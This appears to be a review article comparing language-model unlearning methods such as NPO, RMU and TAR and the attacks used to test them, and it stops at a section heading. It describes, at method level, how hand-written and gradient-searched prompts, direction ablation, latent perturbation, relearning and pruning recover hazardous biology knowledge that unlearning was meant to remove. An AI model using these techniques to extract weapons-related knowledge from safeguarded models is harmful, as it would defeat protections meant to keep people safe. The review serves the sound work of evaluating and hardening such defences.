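# Language model unlearning methods compared under many attacks

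## Unlearning methods and the tests they are judged by

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it stops showing chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. The idea began with privacy. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their personal data, but deleting a record from a company's database does not remove what a model has memorised from it. With large language models, unlearning was also applied to copyrighted text that a model can recite and to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

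Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that privacy is the most workable of these uses because the developer has particular data points to delete. Hazardous knowledge is harder to pin down, and a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless facts that it kept. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue for trying to remove it anyway. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. A model without the knowledge could not reveal it even if such a prompt worked. This argument depends on unlearning actually removing the knowledge, and from 2024 on several groups tested that by attacking unlearned models in many ways at once.

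Unlearning uses a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should forget, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version of the problem, in which the forget set is a known part of the training data and the retain set is all the rest. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Training a large language model from scratch usually costs too much, so researchers look instead for a short extra training run (fine-tuning) that produces a similar model.

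Nobody can list every document that taught a model its virology, so for hazardous knowledge both the forget set and the retain set are samples. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from biomedical papers in PubMed and used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They also prepared a retain set of ordinary biology, but their method worked better with text far removed from the forget set, since closely related text risked reteaching the unwanted material. With Wikitext, however, the model's score on introductory virology, which they wanted to preserve, dropped sharply. Most later work has still kept this arrangement, including *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

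### One objective, three kinds of forget loss

The methods in these comparisons share a template. Each one adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to make a single sum as small as possible:

F(θ) + λ · R(θ)

F is the forget loss, which falls as the model moves away from what it had learned about the forget set. R is the retain loss, which stays low as long as the model still performs well on the retain set. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much R counts. If λ is too low, the model loses abilities it should have kept, and if it is too high, little unlearning happens. For most methods, R is the ordinary training loss, −log p(y|x), averaged over the retain set, where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to text y after prompt x.

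The unlearning runs are short. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) ran each of twelve methods for 125 steps of four examples, or at most 500 forget passages, and tried values of λ between 1 and 5. Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages of up to 512 tokens (word fragments). Both groups started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights that was originally trained on far more text.

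The methods differ mainly in F, and Fan, Wang and colleagues sort their twelve into three families by its form. Divergence-based methods push the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's. The crudest, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the ordinary training loss, so that F = log p(y|x). This loss has no lower bound, and Zhang and colleagues found that the push on an example does not weaken after the model has stopped producing it. The run ends in what they call catastrophic collapse, in which general ability drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish. GradDiff (gradient difference) keeps this forget loss and adds the retain loss to counterbalance it.

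NPO (negative preference optimization) replaces the forget loss itself. With p₀ for the probability under the original model, σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a setting β above zero, the loss for one forget example is

F = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)))

The NPO loss depends on the ratio of the forget text's current probability, p, to its probability before unlearning, p₀. As that ratio shrinks, the loss falls toward zero, its lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show that NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), which also shrinks with the ratio. The weight starts at 1 and, with β set to 1, drops to about 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer, and in the limit NPO becomes gradient ascent.

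The comparison with the original model has a drawback of its own, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, call reference model bias. Since the weight is 1 for every example at the outset, NPO pushes as hard on text that the model barely knew as on text it had memorised. Their variant, SimNPO, drops p₀ and divides by the length of the text, |y|:

F = −(2/β) · log σ(−(β/|y|) · log p(y|x))

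The method now pushes harder to unlearn short answers than long ones, because its developers found short answers harder to unlearn. They report a better balance than NPO's on every benchmark in the paper, though they were testing their own method.

Representation-based methods leave the outputs alone and disrupt the activations, the numbers that the model computes in its middle layers while reading. The usual example is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). If h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer on forget text x, then

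F = ‖h(x) − c · u‖²

where u is a random direction, c is a scaling constant, and the double bars measure distance. Training drags the activations on forget text towards an arbitrary point, so the later layers receive a signal that has nothing to do with the passage. The retain loss takes the same form: on retain text it penalises any distance between the activations now and those of the original model. Li and colleagues introduced the approach, and found it enough to compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it. One version of their paper names the method CUT and replaces the random direction with a calculated one, the difference between the activations for a prompt that casts the model as a novice in the subject and one that casts it as an expert. RR (representation rerouting) uses an angle in place of a distance. It penalises activations on forget text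 for pointing the same way as the original model's.

Refusal-based methods give the model something else to say. The simplest, IDK ("I don't know"), is ordinary training towards a stock refusal r whenever a question x comes from the forget set:

F = −log p(r|x)

Training a model to refuse requires questions, but the WMDP forget set is running prose, so Fan, Wang and colleagues first had GPT-4o rewrite the passages as question-and-answer pairs. DPO (direct preference optimization) was designed to train models on human preferences between two answers. For unlearning, it raises the probability of the refusal relative to the true answer. IDK+AP adds an answer-preservation loss, which rewards the normal answer over a refusal on retain questions, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. ELM (erasing via language modeling) trains the model to match the outputs the original model gives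 after a prefix that casts it as a novice in the hazardous subject.

| Family | What training does to forget-set material | Methods | Hardened versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-based | lowers the probability of the original text | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO | NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
| Representation-based | disrupts activations in the middle layers | RMU, RR | RMU+LAT, TAR |
| Refusal-based | supplies a replacement answer | DPO, IDK+AP, ELM | none |

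This grouping comes from one study, and its boundaries are not sharp. Zhang and colleagues derived NPO by deleting the refusal term from DPO, so the two methods have nearly the same mathematics, but the study puts them in different families because only DPO names a replacement answer. ELM's placement is the most doubtful. Its target is the behaviour of an ignorant model, which need not be a refusal, and the novice prompt in CUT applies a similar idea to activations. ELM could equally be grouped with the methods that move the output away from the original model's. A finding about "refusal-based methods" therefore rests on three rather different procedures. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the field into gradient ascent and its relatives, methods that estimate the influence of single training examples, and methods that confine the update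 to selected weights.

### What the hardened methods add

Anyone who has the weights of an unlearned model can train it further, and a little training often restores the removed knowledge. Four of the twelve methods include a component designed to resist this kind of tampering.

At each training step, LAT (latent adversarial training) searches for a small change to the middle-layer activations that would undo the unlearning, then trains the weights so that the unlearning holds despite that change. The comparisons combine LAT with RMU. TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model to recover the forgotten material, then changes the starting weights so that this attempt recovers less. Each update takes a lot of compute because it includes a small fine-tuning run.

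SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) makes no assumption about what the attacker trains on. Instead of minimising the forget loss at the current weights, it minimises the worst value of the loss anywhere within a small radius ρ of them:

the largest F(θ + δ) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

The intended result is a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights in any direction leave the forget loss low. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, the model stays inside that region. The guarantee holds only within the radius, for which Fan, Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.1.

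IRM (invariant risk minimisation) adds a second dataset to unlearning and penalises solutions that are not also stable on it, so that later training on unrelated material has less effect on the weights that maintain the unlearning. For NPO+IRM, Fan, Wang and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K is also one of the three datasets they use to test resistance to unrelated fine-tuning, so the method has already used that test dataset during unlearning. The four additions help unevenly, and some reduce general ability.

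### WMDP, TOFU and MUSE

Researchers judge these methods on a few shared benchmarks. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of several thousand four-option multiple-choice questions on biology (WMDP-Bio), cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues commissioned the questions from academics and technical consultants. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and exclude anything that experts flagged as sensitive. The model's answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability. A model has unlearned well if its score falls to about 25%, the level of random guessing, while its score holds on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Li and colleagues' own method lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.0%.

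WMDP tests knowledge that a model learned during pretraining, the long first phase of training on web text, books and papers. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes a model on 200 authors that GPT-4 invented, with 20 questions and answers about each. The unlearning task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Because they exist nowhere else, the researchers know exactly where the model learned about them, and they need little compute to train a comparison model without the data on the authors to be removed.

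TOFU's main score, "forget quality", is based on that comparison model. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one. A low ratio means that the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model and the comparison model. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference between the two distributions, but it doesn't prove that there is none.

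MUSE, which Fan, Liu and colleagues use alongside TOFU, also uses content that researchers have trained into the model, in this case news articles and books. It measures verbatim recall, knowledge of the content, and how easily someone could detect that the model had trained on it. On the news task, Fan, Liu and colleagues found that the model trained on the forget articles scored 62.9 on knowledge of them, while a model retrained without those articles still scored 33.3. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 0.0, and the comparison with the retrained model shows that this overshoots by a wide margin.

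WMDP offers no such check. A model that had read general biology but none of the forget papers might well score above the 25% chance level by reasoning and elimination, and no one knows by how much, so chance is a convenient target but not necessarily the right one. TOFU and MUSE have a different problem, because they require fine-tuning the model before unlearning. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that this fine-tuning substantially reduced models' ability to follow instructions. An unlearning method can therefore look harmless to general ability on these benchmarks because the fine-tuning has already damaged it.

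Another difference is that TOFU's forget set contains the facts that its test covers, whereas in WMDP the method is given papers but not the test questions, so a low score means that forgetting has spread from one kind of text to another. Facts that a model learned in a brief fine-tuning run are also probably stored differently in its weights from a subject covered in thousands of documents, which gives some reason to expect that the same attack will recover one more easily than the other. A ranking of methods on TOFU is therefore poor evidence about their ranking on WMDP.

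### Suppression and removal

Knowledge can be missing from a model's answers because it is no longer in the weights (removal) or because it is still there but the model does not show it (suppression). Shankar and colleagues add an intermediate stage in which the internal traces have weakened but an attacker can still recover part of the knowledge. They reserve "true forgetting" for a model that behaves, both internally and in its outputs, like one that never trained on the forget set, and conclude that no method they reviewed achieves it.

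A low test score fits either case, because many different changes to a model lower it. Fan, Wang and colleagues examined the raw scores that unlearned models give the four answer letters on WMDP. NPO had pushed all four down to about the same low level, so the model's "answer" was little more than the letter whose score had fallen least, and the tokens it preferred to all four led to malformed text. RMU had left the overall pattern of scores closer to the original model's but changed the order of the letters. Both changes count as forgetting when measured by multiple-choice accuracy, and so would answering A to every question, provided the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

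Maini and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question about a person may still hold the information. Fan, Liu and colleagues found evidence of this on TOFU when they used IDK, which trains a model to say that it does not know, to remove ten authors. The average truth ratio on the forget set rose only from 0.49 to 0.55, compared with 0.66 for the retrained model. IDK closed about a third of the gap, and the model kept most of its original preference for true answers over false ones.

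Li and colleagues recognized this problem and tested for knowledge that the models' answers might not reveal. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to read the correct option directly from the activations of their unlearned models. The probe did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which they took as a sign that their method, RMU, had done more than hide the knowledge. That inference was too quick, because RMU works by distorting activations on hazardous text, so one would expect it to defeat a probe that reads those activations, whatever the weights still contain. Later attacks on RMU recovered much of the knowledge.

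Attacks are therefore the more informative test. If an attack restores the missing answers without supplying them, the unlearning suppressed the knowledge but left it in the weights. A failed attack is less conclusive, because the knowledge may be gone or the attack may have been too weak or of the wrong kind.

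## The attacks, and how recovered knowledge is scored

An attack on an unlearned model can change the prompt, the activations or the weights, and each takes a different kind of access. Anyone who uses a chatbot can change its prompt. Changing activations takes a copy of the model, and changing weights takes either a copy or a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Che and colleagues call everything beyond the prompt "model tampering". They argue for testing it because some developers publish their weights and others could lose theirs in a leak, so some attackers will have this access. They also consider tampering tests useful for a model whose weights stay private, because nobody can try every prompt, and the worst answer testers find is only a lower bound on what the model might reveal. They compare these tests to structural engineering, where designers test a building under loads well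 above the ones they expect.

An attack that trains the model can also teach it the forgotten subject. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts unlearning as failed only if at least one attack recovers significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by updating them with data that contain little or no information about that subject.

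### Changing the prompt

The mildest changes to a prompt hardly count as attacks. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) used only coherent questions in the benchmark's own language and on its own subject. They still found cases where supposedly unlearned information remained accessible, or where the model had lost much more of its other knowledge than the benchmark indicated. Questions that draw on both the forget set and the retain set caused particular trouble. Most benchmarks test the two sets separately, so a method can score well without being tested on such questions. Thaker and colleagues found that 82% of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in one public list relied on separate forget and retain questions.

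Hand-written attacks need only the ability to send text to the model. Che and colleagues began each question with a short preface presenting it as reference material with checked answers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, used one prompt that told the model not to apologise and another that began its reply with a confident yes. Prompts like these can work when unlearning has mainly changed how the model starts its answer. For example, if the model has learned to open with "I don't know", a different opening may lead it to give its original answer.

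Some attacks use automated search instead of a human writer. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) starts from an arbitrary string of tokens and uses the model's gradients to estimate which substitutions would make the desired answer more probable. It tries the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. Computing the gradients requires the weights, but anyone can type in the finished string. Che and colleagues also tried strings found on one unlearned model against others. Their GCG runs took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes (single runs of the model on an input). BEAST, which picks candidates by the probability the model assigns to the text, took 630 and used no gradients. In PAIR, another language model writes candidate strings and receives the accuracy that each one achieved.

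This kind of search could find a string that forces the model to answer "B" without recovering any knowledge. Che and colleagues guarded against this by requiring a single string to work on any question, since a short fixed string cannot hold the answers to hundreds of questions. They also placed BEAST's string before the answer options, so that the options could not guide the search.

Li and colleagues reported that GCG failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues attribute this to RMU distorting the activations for every later token in the prompt once the model detects hazardous content. GCG normally adds its string after the question, when the distortion has already begun. Their enhanced GCG puts the string before the question, which should keep the model from detecting the subject, and gives extra weight to the earliest tokens. They tuned it on six WMDP questions that the original model had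 answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. It recovered knowledge from RMU, so the earlier failure came from the design of the attack and was not evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

An attacker can also place passages about the forgotten subject before the question, which again takes only the ability to send text. The passages may cue associations that unlearning left intact. They may also contain the answer, which the model could then read without remembering it, so a gain counts as recovery only if the passages leave out the tested facts. There is some reason to expect this attack to do little against RMU, because a hazardous passage would set off the distortion before the question begins. Che and colleagues tried a related attack, filling the prompt with many examples, and dropped it after it consistently failed in their set-up.

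### Reading and changing the activations

The logit lens reads a model's activations without changing the model. A language model turns the activations of its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that same step to an earlier layer. Łucki and colleagues compared the resulting scores for the letters A to D at every layer. In the original Zephyr-7B, the correct answers became readable at layer 19. If unlearning had changed only the layers after that, an attacker could still read the answers at layer 19.

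Wang and colleagues use a stronger reader, training a separate linear decoder for each of several layers on the whole TOFU dataset. That dataset includes the authors the model was supposed to forget, so a decoder might learn some of the answers from its own training. Against RMU, both readers have the same weakness as Li and colleagues' probe.

Direction ablation changes the activations. It builds on an earlier finding about refusal, which Łucki and colleagues cite: a single direction in a model's activations can govern whether it declines a request. They asked whether unlearning leaves a similar direction behind. They ran the original and the unlearned model on the same forget-set questions, averaged the activations of each at every layer, and took the difference between the averages as that layer's direction, d. With d scaled to length 1, the attack replaces the activations h with

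h′ = h − (h · d) d

The product h · d measures how far h extends along d, so the subtraction removes that component and leaves the rest of h unchanged. RMU is an obvious target because its forget loss pulls the activations for hazardous text towards one fixed vector. If unlearning consists mostly of that pull, removing one direction per layer should undo most of it. The attack has less to remove when a method changes the outputs in more scattered ways.

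The attacker needs a copy of the unlearned model whose activations can be altered while it runs. The attack works best when the attacker also has the original model, but Łucki and colleagues found a way to run it without the original, by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on ordinary text.

Latent perturbation adds a vector to the model's activations, and the attacker does not need to know in advance what unlearning did. Che and colleagues used gradients to search for a vector of limited length that raises accuracy when added at an early layer. They added it only at the fixed line of text that introduces every question, so one vector had to work for all questions. A second version adds the vector at the embedding layer, where the model first converts tokens into numbers. Each version took 600 forward passes and 600 backward passes, which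 compute the gradients. GCG takes far more forward passes. The search is easier than GCG's because activations can change by any small amount, while a token can only be swapped for another token.

None of these attacks changes the weights, so Łucki and colleagues conclude that any knowledge the attacks recover must have survived unlearning. This argument is strong for direction ablation. It is slightly weaker for Che and colleagues' vectors, because those were trained on 64 WMDP-Bio questions, but one short vector could hardly store the answers to questions outside that sample.

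### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning attacks differ mainly in their training data. Relearning uses text from the forget domain, while other attacks use related but harmless text, such as ordinary biology papers, or unrelated text. All of them require access to either the weights or a fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on unrelated text could also undo unlearning by accident, for example when a customer adapts a model to school mathematics.

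One reason to expect fine-tuning to work is that a model learns its biology from an enormous body of text, while an unlearning run of the kind described above uses only a few hundred or a few thousand passages. Such a short run may leave the original knowledge largely in place and add a thin change that blocks it. Further training on biology rewards the model for predicting biology text well, and removing the block is the quickest way to improve. Training on unrelated data gives no such reward, so if the knowledge still returns, that suggests the block was fragile enough to break down when the weights changed for other reasons.

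Relearning is the hardest of these attacks to interpret, because the forget set contains the material that the model should have lost. Łucki and colleagues accept that a model can always relearn a subject, and measure how fast it does. They varied the number of training examples from 5 to 1,000 and compared training on the forget set with training on ordinary biology and Wikipedia text. Recovery after a handful of examples suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, because five abstracts cannot teach a model to answer 1,273 questions. A stricter test would compare the unlearned model's learning speed with that of a model that had never seen the forget set, given the same training, but WMDP has no such model.

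The format of the fine-tuning data also matters. Łucki and colleagues turned the fine-tuning texts into multiple-choice questions for the models they had trained with NPO and DPO. Those models had learned to avoid or refuse such questions, so some of the recovery may have been a return of the habit of choosing an option. This still counts as recovery for safety purposes, but it is weaker evidence about whether the models kept the facts themselves.

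Studies also mean different things by "unrelated". Che and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikitext, which they had already used as the retain set. The models had therefore been trained to behave normally on this text during unlearning, and more of it should change the weights less than new material would. Fan and colleagues, in their comparison of twelve methods, instead used school mathematics (GSM8K), classifying sentences as positive or negative (SST-2), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They fine-tuned on these tasks for 250 steps of 32 examples, and relearned for 100 steps of four examples. Relearning did more damage to the unlearning with a twentieth of the examples, which supports their view that the two are distinct kinds of stress, with relearning comparable to a deliberate attack and unrelated fine-tuning to an ordinary change of circumstances.

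Pruning sets some weights to zero and involves no training. Che and colleagues removed the 15% of weights that contribute least to the model's computation, judged by the size of each weight and of the activations that pass through it. This could restore knowledge if unlearning blocks it partly through weights that matter little for anything else. Łucki and colleagues instead scored each weight for its importance on the WMDP forget set and on MMLU, and removed those that mattered for the first but not for the second. These should include the weights that block the knowledge. Because pruning only deletes weights, it cannot add knowledge, and in this respect it gives cleaner evidence than fine-tuning that the knowledge remained after unlearning. Quantization also changes the weights without training, by rounding them all to fewer digits.

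| Attack | Access it needs | Why suppressed knowledge might return |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | ability to send text | a new framing or opening gets past a learned refusal |
| Gradient-searched prompt | weights for the search, text afterwards | the model no longer recognises the forbidden subject |
| Related passages in the prompt | ability to send text | the passages cue associations that unlearning left intact |
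| Logit lens | activations, to read | earlier layers may hold the answer that later layers hide |
| Direction ablation | activations, to change | the attack removes the shift that unlearning introduced |
| Latent perturbation | activations, to change, and gradients | a small push offsets the block |
| Relearning and related fine-tuning | weights or a fine-tuning service | training rewards the model for using what it kept |
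| Unrelated fine-tuning | weights or a fine-tuning service | the block erodes as the weights move |
| Pruning | weights | deletion hits the weights that do the blocking |

### Three scores

Before any attack, a comparison needs a measure of how well unlearning worked and what it cost. Che and colleagues combine the two in an unlearning score. If W₀ and W₁ are the WMDP-Bio accuracies of the original and the unlearned model, and U₀ and U₁ are their scores for general ability, then

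S = [(W₀ − W₁) − (U₀ − U₁)] / (W₀ − 0.25)

The score is the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the drop in general ability, divided by the most that WMDP-Bio accuracy can fall before it reaches chance. A model scores 1 if its WMDP-Bio accuracy falls to chance and it loses no general ability, and the original model scores 0. Che and colleagues measure general ability as a weighted average of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval (one quarter each), and MT-Bench (one half). MT-Bench rates long written answers out of ten, and they rescale its ratings to run from 0 to 1. It gets the largest weight because it is the only one of the three that measures fluency.

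RMU lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44, and lowered general ability by 0.06. Its score is (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45, or 0.84. TAR lowered accuracy by 0.42 but also lowered general ability by 0.38, so it scored 0.09.

Che and colleagues calculate the unlearning score before any attack, so it doesn't measure resistance. To measure resistance, they report worst-case accuracy, the highest WMDP-Bio accuracy that any attack in the suite reached. The best prompt attack on RMU reached 0.34 and the best tampering attack reached 0.57, so RMU's worst-case accuracy is 0.57.

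A worst-case score, the maximum over all attacks tried, can rise but never fall as attacks are added. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different worst cases without contradicting each other if one uses three attacks and the other eleven, or if one spends more effort tuning the same attack. Some of the rise may also be chance. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, which gives an accuracy near 30% a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If eleven attacks only changed the answers at random, the best would score about two points above the average (somewhat less in practice, because they share the same questions), so gains of one or two points in a worst-case column deserve little attention.

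The list of attacks also has no natural limit. Enough relearning will teach the subject to any model, even one that never knew it, so every method would fail if the attack budget were unlimited. Worst-case accuracy is therefore meaningful only alongside the attack budget used to measure it.

To compare models that started and ended at different levels, one can divide the accuracy that an attack restored by the accuracy that unlearning had taken away:

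recovered share = (attacked − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

For RMU this is (0.57 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26), or about 70%. For TAR, whose accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.36 under the strongest attack, it is 0.08 / 0.42, or about 19%. The published accuracies are rounded to two decimals, so the true shares could be from 68% to 73% for RMU and from 17% to 21% for TAR.

If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75k. Converting all three accuracies to k to correct for guessing leaves the recovered share unchanged. This share is unreliable when unlearning removed little, because dividing by a small number magnifies small errors. Łucki and colleagues focus on the biology questions partly for this reason. On WMDP-Cyber, the gap between the original and unlearned models is much smaller, and their results vary more.

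The share can also exceed 100%. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the best prompt attack raised the score of the original model, which had unlearned nothing, from 0.70 to 0.75. That gain came from better test-taking or from the help a well-chosen string gives any model, and the same effects may account for a small part of an unlearned model's gain.

### When damage looks like resistance

| | Original | RMU | TAR |
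|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio accuracy, no attack | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| WMDP-Bio accuracy, strongest attack | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Recovered share | n/a | about 70% | about 19% |
| MMLU | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| MT-Bench (written answers) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Unlearning score | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

TAR's much lower recovered share doesn't show that it removed knowledge more successfully, because a model that can barely write can also have a low recovered share. TAR's score for written answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12, or about 1.2 out of ten, and Che and colleagues confirmed by reading its output that it struggled with basic fluency. Its MMLU score fell by only ten points, which barely reveals the damage, because picking one of four letters is much easier than writing a paragraph. Fan and colleagues suspect a similar effect in divergence-based methods, whose resistance to prompt attacks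 may partly reflect a reduced ability to generate any text.

However, a damaged model can still be vulnerable to attack. GradDiff was nearly as damaged as TAR, scoring 0.13 on written answers, yet the strongest attack raised its knowledge score from 0.25 to 0.67, a recovered share of about 93%. Fine-tuning can restore a damaged model's knowledge as well as its fluency. TAR is trained against this kind of attack, so some of its resistance may be real, but we can't tell how much because the model is so damaged.

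Che and colleagues discount TAR's robustness as unremarkable, which is sensible for a developer who has to choose a method today. It remains unclear whether a gentler version of TAR, tuned to keep more of the model's fluency, would still resist attacks. The same question arises for any two methods that strike different balances between forgetting and usefulness.

### Comparing methods at equal retained ability

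Wang and colleagues propose to remove the difference before comparing. They mix the weights from before unlearning, θ₀, with the weights from after it, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

The mixed model is the original model at α = 0 and the unlearned one at α = 1. In tests by Wang and colleagues, retained and forgotten knowledge both changed smoothly between the two ends, so they could search for the largest α at which the mixed model kept a set share of the original model's score on retained data. They set the share at 95% for Phi-1.5, a small model, and 90% for Llama-2-7B. Once every method has roughly the same retained score, the one with the lowest score on the forget set ranks best. Tuning each method's own settings could in principle also equalize the retained scores, but Wang and colleagues found those settings too sensitive to hit a target score, and each attempt requires a new unlearning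 run.

They measure both kinds of knowledge by extraction strength. For a reference answer y of |y| tokens, they find the smallest number k of opening tokens the model must be given to complete the rest exactly, and the score is 1 − k/|y|. A model that needs the first quarter of an answer to complete the rest scores 0.75.

The adjustment can reverse the conclusion about whether a method unlearned well. Before it, gradient ascent scored near zero on the forget set, which looks like excellent unlearning, but also near zero on retained data. On the TOFU task of forgetting ten authors with Llama-2-7B, the original model's extraction strength on those authors was 0.77. After mixing, it was still 0.70 for gradient ascent, compared with 0.11 for NPO. Nearly all of gradient ascent's apparent forgetting had come from damage to the model. But when the same model had to forget only two authors, gradient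 ascent did better than NPO, scoring 0.13 to NPO's 0.25, so the ranking depends on the task even after this correction.

The models are matched only approximately: with Llama-2-7B, the target for retained data was about 0.745, and the mixed models landed between 0.70 and 0.79. This mismatch is far too small to explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.11 on the forget set, but it could change the order of methods with closer scores. A more serious limit is that Wang and colleagues matched the models on their recall of TOFU answers, and models that match there may still differ in how well they converse or follow instructions. They also made these comparisons without attacking the mixed models, so the results rank methods by how much knowledge they hide when performance on retained data is about equal. To settle the question about TAR, someone would have to restore its fluency by mixing and then attack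 the mixed model.

### Which measures survive an attack

Wang and colleagues tested five candidate measures, and extraction strength performed best. The others were perplexity, which reflects how improbable the correct text is under the model; ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference; exact memorisation, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly; and KL divergence, the distance between its predictions and those of the original model.

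They reasoned that an attack will change any score, but a good measure's scores should change in an orderly way. If the scores after an attack are a linear function of the scores before it, the models keep the same ranking, and the measure was probably tracking something deeper than surface behaviour. They computed each measure before and after four attacks (jailbreak prompts, decoding from middle layers, relearning, and randomly replacing 5% of the tokens in the reference text) on models produced from two base models, three sizes of forget set and four methods. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores for each measure and attack.

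Relearning disrupted the measures most, and ROUGE-L was the least stable. Under decoding from middle layers, perplexity on retained data before the attack correlated negatively with perplexity after it, so models that looked better before tended to look worse afterward. Extraction strength was the most stable measure under both attacks. Under the two milder attacks, it was about as stable as perplexity.

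This is a reasonable way to weed out fragile measures, but it does not prove that the remaining measure reflects knowledge, because a measure can be stable when it responds to very little. Extraction strength requires an exact completion, so a model that gives the right fact in other words may get no credit. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculate it on paraphrased answers. They concede that relearning can change the knowledge itself, and give more weight to the jailbreak and decoding results. They ran the test only on TOFU and left out multiple-choice accuracy, the measure that most comparisons of hazardous-knowledge unlearning rely on, because they considered it too dependent on hand-written questions.

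### Multiple choice and open-ended answers

Łucki and colleagues chose multiple-choice accuracy because it can detect knowledge that a refusal would hide. The test uses the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model that would reply "I can't help with that" is still marked correct if it favours the right letter.

Multiple-choice scoring is weak because a single letter reveals so little, as the letter scores of NPO and RMU showed. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, both models switch from the correct letter to the same wrong one, but when asked to answer freely, the NPO model repeats a meaningless fragment and the RMU model writes a garbled sentence. Fan and colleagues instead let the model write an answer, then use a second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to decide whether the reference answer follows from it. The entailment score is the share of questions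 for which it does. Two sample answers before each question show the expected format, so that the model doesn't fail merely for answering in the wrong style.

Multiple-choice accuracy and entailment scores can give very different results. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an entailment score of 0.70. After unlearning, NPO and RMU have nearly identical multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP-Bio, 0.28 and 0.27, but entailment scores of 0.02 and 0.16. ELM, a refusal-based method, has an entailment score of 0.38, more than half of the original. Fan and colleagues repeated the scoring with a larger judge and with GPT-4o-mini, and the pattern held, although GPT-4o-mini scored most models lower, including the original at 0.62.

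A low entailment score is ambiguous in the same way as a low recovered share. A broken model scores close to zero because gibberish implies nothing, but so would a model that knows all the answers and declines every question. Fan and colleagues therefore also run open-ended tests of general ability, using IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and the mathematics problems in GSM8K. NPO did much worse than RMU on these, even though the two families of method had looked comparable on multiple-choice tests of general ability, so NPO's near-perfect forgetting was in part a loss of the ability to write.

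Free-form answers can also show that an attack recovered less than its multiple-choice accuracy suggests. Łucki and colleagues found that the prefixes that best restored RMU's multiple-choice accuracy did not always restore its ability to hold a conversation. Other prefixes easily restored this ability, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. An attacker who wants usable instructions needs a model that can both converse and answer correctly, and worst-case multiple-choice accuracy measures only the latter.

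The choice of questions also limits what the scores show, whatever the format of the answers. Che and colleagues ran their models on a separate biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute, and the results correlated with WMDP-Bio accuracy at 0.64. After they controlled for that accuracy, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio predicted little about how the models did on the other evaluation. Pruning and unrelated fine-tuning were the exceptions.

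## The first multi-attack studies in 2024

Until 2024, researchers who proposed an unlearning method usually checked only that the model did badly on the forget set and still did well elsewhere. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 earlier papers and found that none had tried questions in another language or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and only one had tried fine-tuning.

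### Eight tests on one model

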